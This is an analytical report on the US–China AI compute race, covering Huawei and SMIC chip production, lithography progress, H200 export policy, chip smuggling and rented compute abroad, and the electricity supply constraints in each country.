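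Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, compares total stocks of compute instead of yearly production. It counts the compute installed in the United States and all the compute Chinese firms can use, including foreign chips. Under strictly enforced US controls, the note projects an American lead in 2030 of 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production expands weakly and 5 to 1 if it expands well. Domestic production alone therefore changes the lead more than threefold. The 5 to 1 case is demanding because Rhodium expects a lead of 12 to 1 in 2027 under the same controls, so China's stock would have to grow by a factor 2.4 times as large as the American stock's over three years.

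### Linking and stacking chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, links 72 chips in one rack. Based on the chips' rated speeds, the Huawei system can do about 289 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, compared with about 180 for an NVL72 with B300 chips. The Huawei system is about 60 percent faster, but it uses more than five times as many chips and more electricity.

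This impressive engineering can let Chinese companies run models too large for a few Ascends. But all 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 would fill only about 3,900 such systems, while Nvidia's production would fill about 82,000 racks.

Larger systems also lose some of their speed to communication. Within a CloudMatrix, every chip can exchange data with the others at full speed. Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips, too many for that kind of network. Neighbouring chips will have fast links, but data between distant chips will pass through shared connections that may become congested.

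How well Huawei's chips perform depends on the model and on whether they are used to run it or train it. Many current models consist of "experts", smaller networks of which only a few process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips suits Huawei, because each chip does less work and most messages between chips are tiny. Training is harder, and when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software could improve quickly as Chinese labs use it and report faults, but Epoch considers it years behind Nvidia's.

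Huawei's longer-term plan is *LogicFolding*, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. Huawei is starting with phones, and reports that its folded 2026 phone chip fits 54 percent more transistors into each square millimetre and can either use 41 percent less power or run 13 percent faster. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030. Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, while TSMC plans to start producing chips of that class in 2029.

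The plan suits China's strengths. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses the required bonding technique. Export controls also don't cover most of the bonding machines. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

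But AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. They give off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and their larger dies have lower yields. If 70 percent of small dies work, about half of all random pairs have two good dies. With 800-square-millimetre dies at the same defect rate, fewer than 2 percent of pairs do. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but Epoch expects LogicFolding to depend mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, including their faulty dies.

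A folded chip also needs two layers of silicon from SMIC instead of one. Folding can make each chip faster and help Huawei get more compute from scarce memory, but it would do little to relieve a shortage of logic wafers. Nvidia plans to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in an AI chip, and each of Nvidia's layers would be about twice as dense as Huawei's.

### New factories and Chinese lithography machines

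SMIC is adding capacity. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that it is expanding its Beijing plants for 7- and 14-nanometre chips. Zhao expects depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, to rise by about 30 percent in 2026, which suggests that SMIC has put a lot of new machinery into use. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026, Global Times) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and quotes industry observers who consider China's move to domestic chips irreversible. They may be right about the shift, but the revenue comes from all of SMIC's products, so we can't tell from it how many AI chips the company makes.

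China's chip factories still depend on foreign lithography machines. SMIC made its first 7-nanometre chips with ASML machines it had stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. To escape the controls entirely, China needs to make its own lithography machines.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by placing water between the lens and the wafer. The chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong were due to receive the first machines that year. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated this as an embarrassment for forecasters, because a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a research group, had expected Chinese immersion DUV to reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s.

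The forecast may still be right. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* defines the milestone as commercial-scale production of machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at about five immersion machines a year and ASML's at 130. Quality is also a problem. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware likened the best Chinese DUV machine to a 2008 ASML model designed for 32-nanometre chips, and estimated that making chips below 10 nanometres would take redesigned machines and several more years.

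The forecast's method also has a weakness, because it starts from how long the world's chip industry, and ASML in particular, took to develop each technology. Chinese engineers could be faster because they know the technology works and can study finished machines. They could also be slower, because ASML could buy the best parts from anywhere. Each of ASML's most advanced machines has about 100,000 components from around 5,000 suppliers, according to remarks by Chinese chip company executives reported by Techzine.

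China is further from making its own EUV machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source, which it says has 90 percent Chinese components and could reach the market in three to five years. Its output is 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). That is far less than a commercial factory needs, since weaker light means longer exposures and fewer wafers an hour. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a complete prototype machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, but it has made no chips.

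Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, and Ahn had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. These are good reasons to discount the announcements, but they don't rule out progress that China keeps secret.

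### Whether chips are like solar panels

Sceptics of the American lead can point to China's success in other industries. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and has the longest high-speed rail network, though it began well behind foreign companies in all three industries. If state money, large factories and fierce competition worked there, they might also work for chips.

Access to foreign technology is one important difference. Chinese solar companies bought their early production lines from Western suppliers, and Chinese train makers licensed designs from companies such as Siemens and Kawasaki. They could start with equipment that worked and then make it cheaper. SMIC can't buy an EUV machine at any price, so China must develop the equipment as well as the chips.

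AI chips also improve faster than railways or solar panels, and old ones lose much more of their value. A railway that matches the foreign technology of ten years ago still carries passengers well, and a slightly less efficient solar panel sells for slightly less. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times the rated speed of Huawei's best to 17.5 times in 2027, even though Huawei is improving too.

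Parts of chipmaking do resemble the earlier industries. DRAM is a standard product for which large factories and steady gains in yield matter a lot, so CXMT may be the closest parallel to a solar company. Packaging is also similar, because China has the experience and can buy most of the tools. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that surround lithography. KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so this comparison overstates their strength, but Chinese factories can clearly buy more of their machines at home than they once could.

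The record of those industries is therefore a better guide to memory and packaging than to lithography. It supports Epoch's forecast that the memory shortage will ease, but it gives much less reason to expect Chinese EUV machines soon. Without those machines, the speed of each chip remains a problem.

### America's chips come from Taiwan

The United States doesn't make most of its AI chips either. Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips, according to ITIF (2025), and the American share in 2022 was zero. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes the logic chips, and two of Nvidia's three HBM suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The American advantage in chip production comes from design and access to allies' factories.

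New American factories may take too long to change this. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, and President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that Taiwanese investment will make a meaningful difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water. A factory that makes only logic chips also wouldn't be enough, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin system depends on 150 partners in Taiwan.

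A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would threaten all of this. Bloomberg Economics (2026) doesn't consider war imminent, but estimates that a US-China conflict over the island would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output.

A chip supply shock would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. Epoch uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace chips through the economy and to model both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains. China's exposure is probably high because its factories put so many chips into phones, computers and other goods.

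Such a measure helps judge whether Beijing would risk a war, but it doesn't show who would lose more AI compute. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips. China would lose new Nvidia chips too, but SMIC could keep making logic chips for Huawei on the mainland. China's economy could therefore suffer more even as the American lead in new compute disappeared. The United States would still have the larger stock of existing compute.

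China can also put pressure on American chipmakers without a war. They get more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). Even a small share matters because a factory may be unable to replace a particular material quickly. Meanwhile, Beijing is preparing to do without chips made in Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC.

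## Foreign chips: what export policy lets through

Chinese factories won't make enough AI chips to meet the country's needs for years, but China can also get chips from abroad. China has spare electricity and building capacity but too few chips to use them, so each foreign chip it gets puts some of that capacity to use. Nvidia's H200 is the most disputed chip. It has better memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so it counts as one H100e. Three million H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. If they ran as efficiently as OpenAI's fleet, they would need about 3.3 gigawatts of IT power, which China could easily supply.

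Chinese labs benefit from foreign chips wherever the chips are, but China's faster construction helps only if the chips are in China. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia gives it more compute, but the chip runs on Malaysian electricity in a Malaysian building.

### From the first ban to the November 2026 rule

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia designed slightly slower versions for the Chinese market. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia then produced the much slower H20. In December 2024 Washington also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

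The second Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December it said it would approve the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. CFR points out that each H200 also contains a type of HBM that Nvidia's suppliers may not sell to China separately. In January 2026 officials began to review H200 export applications one by one. The chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which collects a 25 percent tariff on them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

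Policy towards other countries was just as unsettled. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. They also need a licence to send the chips to any country if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that rents substantial compute to Chinese companies.

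The new rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved. Huawei once exploited this route. According to CFR, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910C chips, which use two dies each.

### H200 sales stall on the Chinese side

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia H200 exports to China, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

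By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

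On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, has since returned as chief executive, but The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported no sign in late November that the restrictions were easing. At the start of December, American law still allowed H200 sales under licence, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and Beijing was keeping out most of those it had already sent.

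Only small quantities got through. Kress reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of Nvidia's announced total revenue of $115.8 billion. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is a little under 100,000 H200s. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. If all ten approved buyers had received as many, the total would be about 100,000.

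The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with these sales. At the same price, those chips would cost $15 billion, six times the revenue Kress reported. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or had booked them under server makers in other countries, or perhaps the reported number is too high. If the number is right, the stockpile matters more than Nvidia's halt. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have presumably cleared US controls already. Beijing could let them in whenever it chose, which would increase ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China by a third.

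### Two forecasts and what happened

When Trump announced the H200 decision, CFR estimated the effect of large sales. It assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026, about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce that year, and 4.5 million in 2027. It used high estimates of China's own production to avoid exaggerating the effect. Even so, the 2026 chips alone would have given China more computing power than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would have come to 750,000 each, enough for a single data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then running.

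Epoch's later estimates support the calculation. They put Huawei's output at 880,000 H100e in 2026 and only about 1 million in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. But sales fell far short of what CFR had assumed. Chinese companies received perhaps 3 percent of the three million, and even adding the whole Hong Kong stockpile would bring the total to less than a quarter.

CFR also misjudged Beijing. When China blocked the H20 in 2025, CFR thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China was then offered a much better chip and has kept most of those out too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, offers a better explanation in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's superior hardware.

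Early in 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald made a more cautious forecast of the chips China would acquire that year, including those it made itself. Grunewald expected the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so the central forecast is 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million.

| Source of chips | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Outcome so far (H100e) |
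|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | about 100,000, plus 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 (Epoch's estimate for the year) |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | 120,000 | unknown |
| **Total** | **800,000** | **about 1 million without smuggling or Hong Kong** |

Grunewald's total looks reasonable, but it contains two large errors that offset each other. Grunewald expected American chips to make up most of China's supply, but Beijing turned most of them away. Grunewald also expected the HBM shortage to hold Huawei back much more than it did. Huawei got around part of the shortage with stockpiled foreign memory and with chips that contain no HBM. Those chips are less useful than H200s for much AI work, so the compute China acquired is worth less than the total suggests.

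### Smuggled chips

Beijing's import policy does not stop smugglers, who can also supply the Blackwell chips that Washington won't license. In a typical scheme, a company in South-East Asia buys servers legally and then sends them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total compute.

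Malaysian trade data are better evidence that smuggling occurs than that it is as large as estimated. China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. If all of that paid for smuggled AI servers at around $35,000 per H100e, it would account for about 90,000 H100e, or one-seventh of Epoch's median estimate. The rest would have to reach China through other countries, or through Malaysia under false descriptions that keep it out of both countries' server statistics. Some of the gap may also not come from smuggling, because the two countries can record the same shipment differently.

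At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that the company's advanced chips had reached China through smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He expressed regret about the smuggling but maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

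Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's inquiry is weak evidence because a seller has little reason to find that its customer broke the law. Huang's admission that chips were smuggled is stronger evidence because it was against the company's interest, but it doesn't help to choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

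### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid both the American ban and Beijing's import limits by leaving the chips in another country and using them over the internet. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a statement by the committee's chair, Tim Scott, who cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Renting chips abroad also gives Chinese labs better chips than they can buy. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, says this training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

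Nobody has a reliable count of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs records don't capture it because the chips never enter China, and Nvidia's accounts show who bought a chip but not who rents it. A cloud company can also switch the same chips from an American customer to a Chinese one within a day, or sign the contract with a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary. While renting needed no licence, cloud companies filed no applications that officials could have used to calculate a total.

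A single large site can quickly increase the amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent. Grunewald left rented chips out of the forecast because the companies renting them don't own them, but expected Oracle's largest cluster for ByteDance in South-East Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300s by the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e, more than 60 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese renting a few months earlier.

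Financial figures give a rough idea of the demand. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data centre revenue next year. At $40,000 for a B300, that would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e, about three or four times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies were renting. Not all of the lost sales would have served Chinese users, because the rule also requires licences for other buyers in the five newly restricted countries. Some critics attribute as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. That would be about 1.4 million H100e in the latest quarter, which is hard to believe unless renting or smuggling has grown enormously since the start of the year.

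The new rule is strict on paper. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, presents it as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The ByteDance cluster would be more than 800 times the threshold. A cloud company can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work as a single system. The rule also covers a Singapore subsidiary if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

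Enforcement against existing data centres is less certain. Morrison Foerster explains that operators already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company like Oracle, which needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, but less so to an operator that has all the chips it wants. The firm also calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and the public can comment on the rule until January. A month before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress forecast that Chinese companies would be renting 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. That number will probably be much too high if Washington grants few licences.

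The licence applications should at least produce the first official record of who rents which chips. If the rule works, Chinese companies will have a stronger reason to ask Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang's case against the controls is partly about money. In April 2026 he told Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". According to CFR, China supplied 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The same share of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue would be $23 billion to $29 billion, about ten times what it sold in China under licence.

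So far, though, Nvidia has had little trouble finding other buyers. Its revenue doubled in a year, and CFR argued in December 2025 that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. While supply is short, many of the chips it can't sell in China go to other customers. Losing the Chinese market would cost Nvidia much more if demand elsewhere fell and left it with unsold chips.

The argument that export controls push China towards self-sufficiency is harder to dismiss. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their money pays for Huawei's next chips. Their engineers also find faults in Huawei's software and write programs for its hardware, which weakens Nvidia's software advantage. This reasoning supports selling China finished chips, but not the EUV machines it could use to make better chips itself, so one can accept Huang's argument and still favour strict controls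 on equipment.

Anthropic replies, correctly, that Beijing's chip programmes came first. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan made domestic chips a priority in 2015. American controls on chipmaking equipment began later, under the first Trump administration, and the broad ban on AI chips came in 2022. So the controls did not create China's ambition, though they could have made it more urgent.

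China's treatment of the H200 is the most useful recent evidence. Beijing limited imports of the chip even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push towards self-sufficiency, the offer of a good American chip should have weakened that push. Beijing's limits favour Anthropic's side, because they suggest that selling chips will not keep China dependent on Nvidia if Beijing won't allow it. Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing became cautious because Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, and that a single offer of H200s could not undo the damage already done.

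Comparing different kinds of chip would give better evidence. American controls cover AI processors and HBM, but Chinese companies can still buy ordinary memory and older types of processor from abroad. If the controls speed up Chinese production, investment and output should have risen faster after 2022 in the restricted products than in the unrestricted ones, allowing for earlier trends. Similar growth in both would suggest that Beijing's plans matter more. The comparison is imperfect because controls on chipmaking machines hold back Chinese production of advanced chips while controls on sales create demand for them. But the Chinese memory maker CXMT has grown quickly while using less than a tenth of its wafers for HBM, which at least shows that a Chinese chipmaker can expand in a product its customers may still buy abroad.

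Releasing the 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong onto the Chinese market would test more directly whether export controls increase Huawei's sales. If Huawei's orders then fell, that would be good evidence that American chips displace Chinese ones, and so that withholding them helps Huawei. If Huawei still sold everything it could make, its sales would be limited by production rather than demand, and the controls could not be adding many. The second result seems more likely for now, because SMIC's best production lines are already in demand and Chinese companies are short of compute.

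If the controls have sped up China's chipmaking, the size of that effect matters. Even if they were responsible for every chip Huawei made in 2026, which is far more than anyone argues, China would have gained 880,000 H100e that year. CFR's scenario of open sales would have given it three million, of better quality, so the controls would still have left China with less compute. But that comparison assumes Beijing would have let the chips in, and in 2026 it mostly did not. It also covers only one year. If the controls helped China reach Epoch's optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030, the gain could eventually exceed the compute it had gone without.

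## Electricity: how much each country has and how much its chips need

China has enough electricity to run every AI chip it is likely to make, buy or smuggle in the next few years. The United States gets many more chips and has much less electricity to spare. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American compute, while Epoch AI thinks American supply will probably keep up with demand. The chip argument assumes that the United States can power the chips its companies buy, so it holds only if Epoch is right or nearly right.

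### Capacity, output and power at a site

Yew and Wen put electricity generation in 2025 at 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in China and about 4.4 trillion in the United States. That is an average output of about 1,210 gigawatts in China and 500 in the United States. China's lead in new construction is much larger. In 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than eight times the 51 gigawatts added by the United States. China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, which is more than the European Union's total capacity. That would average 300 gigawatts a year, a slower pace than in 2024.

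A power plant's capacity is the most it can produce, and its output is what it actually produces. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts American capacity at 1,251 gigawatts, so average output is about 40 percent of capacity. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and gas plants sit idle when demand is low. China wants two-thirds of its new capacity to come from renewables, so adding the 1,500 gigawatts of capacity will raise its average output by far less.

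Data centres run day and night, so grid planners care about *firm capacity*, the demand that a plant can reliably serve when the grid is under most strain. Solar power counts for little on this measure, and for less as developers build more of it, because all the panels produce at the same hours. *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that peak solar output in Texas rose from 4 to about 30 gigawatts in five years, while the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 to 39 percent of its value in the most expensive hour. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover four-hour shortages, adding another does little for the longer shortages that remain.

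In *US Grid Constraints*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to 40,000 American generating units. They expect the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts each of solar panels and batteries a year, but barely 15 gigawatts of firm capacity, rising to just over 20 by 2030. No equally careful figure exists for China. The non-renewable third of its plan is 100 gigawatts a year, mostly from plants that can run at night, so China's advantage in firm capacity might be about seven to one before subtracting the old plants it closes. That ratio is smaller than OpenAI's but still very large.

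A developer can't tell from national totals whether a particular site has power. Electricity travels over lines of limited capacity, and when the lines from cheap plants are full, the grid operator has to switch on more expensive ones nearby. Works in Progress estimates that such inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023. Data centres make the problem worse by clustering. They use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) stresses that a few places account for most of that use.

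China could have local power shortages too, but visitors haven't found many. After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, told readers that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", Fortune (2025) reported. One guided tour is weak evidence about a whole country, but Ma's account fits the calculation that China's AI chips need little power.

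### OpenAI's "electron gap"

Lehane made the best-known argument from these figures in his October 2025 letter to the White House. OpenAI's public summary shortens it to "Electrons are the new oil." Lehane wrote that China treats electricity capacity as the foundation of industrial competitiveness and aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024, China accounted for more than half of the world's growth in electricity, and the United States for 12 percent. He argued that the American advantage in AI depends on electricity, and that the country's economy and security depend on that advantage. In his view, the United States can't keep it if the gap in electricity persists and a "regulatory chokehold" stops the country from building.

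The letter lists other obstacles besides regulation. Buyers of critical grid equipment often wait more than two years. The Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years. A handful of foreign suppliers dominate copper, aluminium, rare earths and the special steel used in transformers. There are also too few workers. OpenAI's building plans alone would need, over the next five years, about 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics.

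Lehane's target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year is meant to replace old plants and meet ordinary growth in demand as well as supply AI. The wider tax credits in the letter would cover transformers, AI servers and data centres. The letter also proposes a national reserve of copper and other materials, enforceable deadlines for grid studies, and quicker connections for large users that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is short of power.

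The letter's list of American problems is sound, but its comparison with China adds less than it seems to. American AI companies run short of power when American supply falls behind American demand, however much China builds. The target also counts capacity of every kind, so the country could meet it largely with solar panels and still lack firm power. The AI lead depends on how much power each country's chips need and whether that much is available.

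### What a year's chips need

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus and SpaceX's Colossus 2 give a rough answer. The figures for the American site come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI expects Horinger to gain a building with newer chips in 2028.

| | Chips | IT power | Compute (H100e) | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
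| Horinger, planned building | Ascend 950 | about 135 MW | about 37,000 | 3.6 kW |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same rated speed. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports a similar gap, with Huawei's system using 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing.

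Oddly, the planned building looks less efficient than the existing ones. Epoch assumes that it will hold 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which works out to 1.8 kilowatts and about half an H100e per chip, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The 950 has smaller dies and a lower rated speed than the 910C. The building isn't finished, so the 3.6 figure is a projection and could easily be too high.

Epoch AI's estimates of chip production then give the power that a year's chips need:

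Huawei: 880,000 H100e × 2.1 to 3.6 kW ≈ 1.8 to 3.2 GW

Nvidia: 23 million H100e × 0.85 kW ≈ 20 GW

These figures are for IT power. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so Huawei's 2026 chips need between 2 and 5 gigawatts. China plans to add 300 gigawatts of capacity a year, about 100 of it non-renewable. Even at the top of the range, a year's worth of Huawei chips would use less than 2 percent of that new capacity, or about 5 percent of the non-renewable part. Letting in the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would add less than a gigawatt of demand.

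Nvidia sells worldwide, so the United States doesn't have to supply all of the 20 gigawatts. If it takes 78 percent of Nvidia's chips, the same as the American share of all compute added in the first half of 2026, those chips will need about 15 gigawatts of IT power, or 18 to 23 gigawatts with overheads. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who count data centres building by building, independently expect American data centres to add 21 gigawatts in 2026. The American grid adds about 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year, and factories, homes and electric cars also need some of that.

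China therefore has power to spare, while supply in the United States is tight. Rui Ma (2025) describes the two countries as having opposite problems, with the United States short of power and China short of efficient hardware for turning power into compute. Huawei's 2026 output would need only 0.75 gigawatts if its chips were as efficient as Colossus 2. Because they are less efficient, China needs an extra 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which makes models more expensive to run but is very little relative to the size of its power system. An American developer with a fixed amount of power would lose more than half its compute if it used such chips.

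If China solved its chip problem, it could probably still power its chips without difficulty, provided they keep getting more efficient. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year. At 3.6 kilowatts each, these would need 43 to 65 gigawatts of IT power, a large part of the firm capacity China adds in a year. But efficiency should improve by then. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the usual gain for AI hardware at about 40 percent a year, and four years of that would cut the need to between 11 and 17 gigawatts.

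The same 40 percent yearly gain in chip efficiency helps the United States, but not enough to keep its power demand level. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power demand still grows almost 1.9-fold a year.

### Why American power arrives slowly

A new power plant must pass through the interconnection queue before it can sell electricity. According to Works in Progress, the grid operator first simulates the grid at peak demand to see whether the plant would overload any equipment, then quotes the developer a price for the upgrades. If the developer accepts, the operator designs the connection and quotes a second price. The utility starts the upgrades only after the two sides sign an agreement. The median wait from request to signature was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. The median time for the whole process rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in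 2023.

On most grids, the operator handles connection requests in order of arrival and charges almost nothing to file them. Developers therefore file speculative requests, or several for the same project in different places, to find out where connecting is cheap. They have withdrawn 72 percent of all requests since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of projects later in the queue, because the operator had assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

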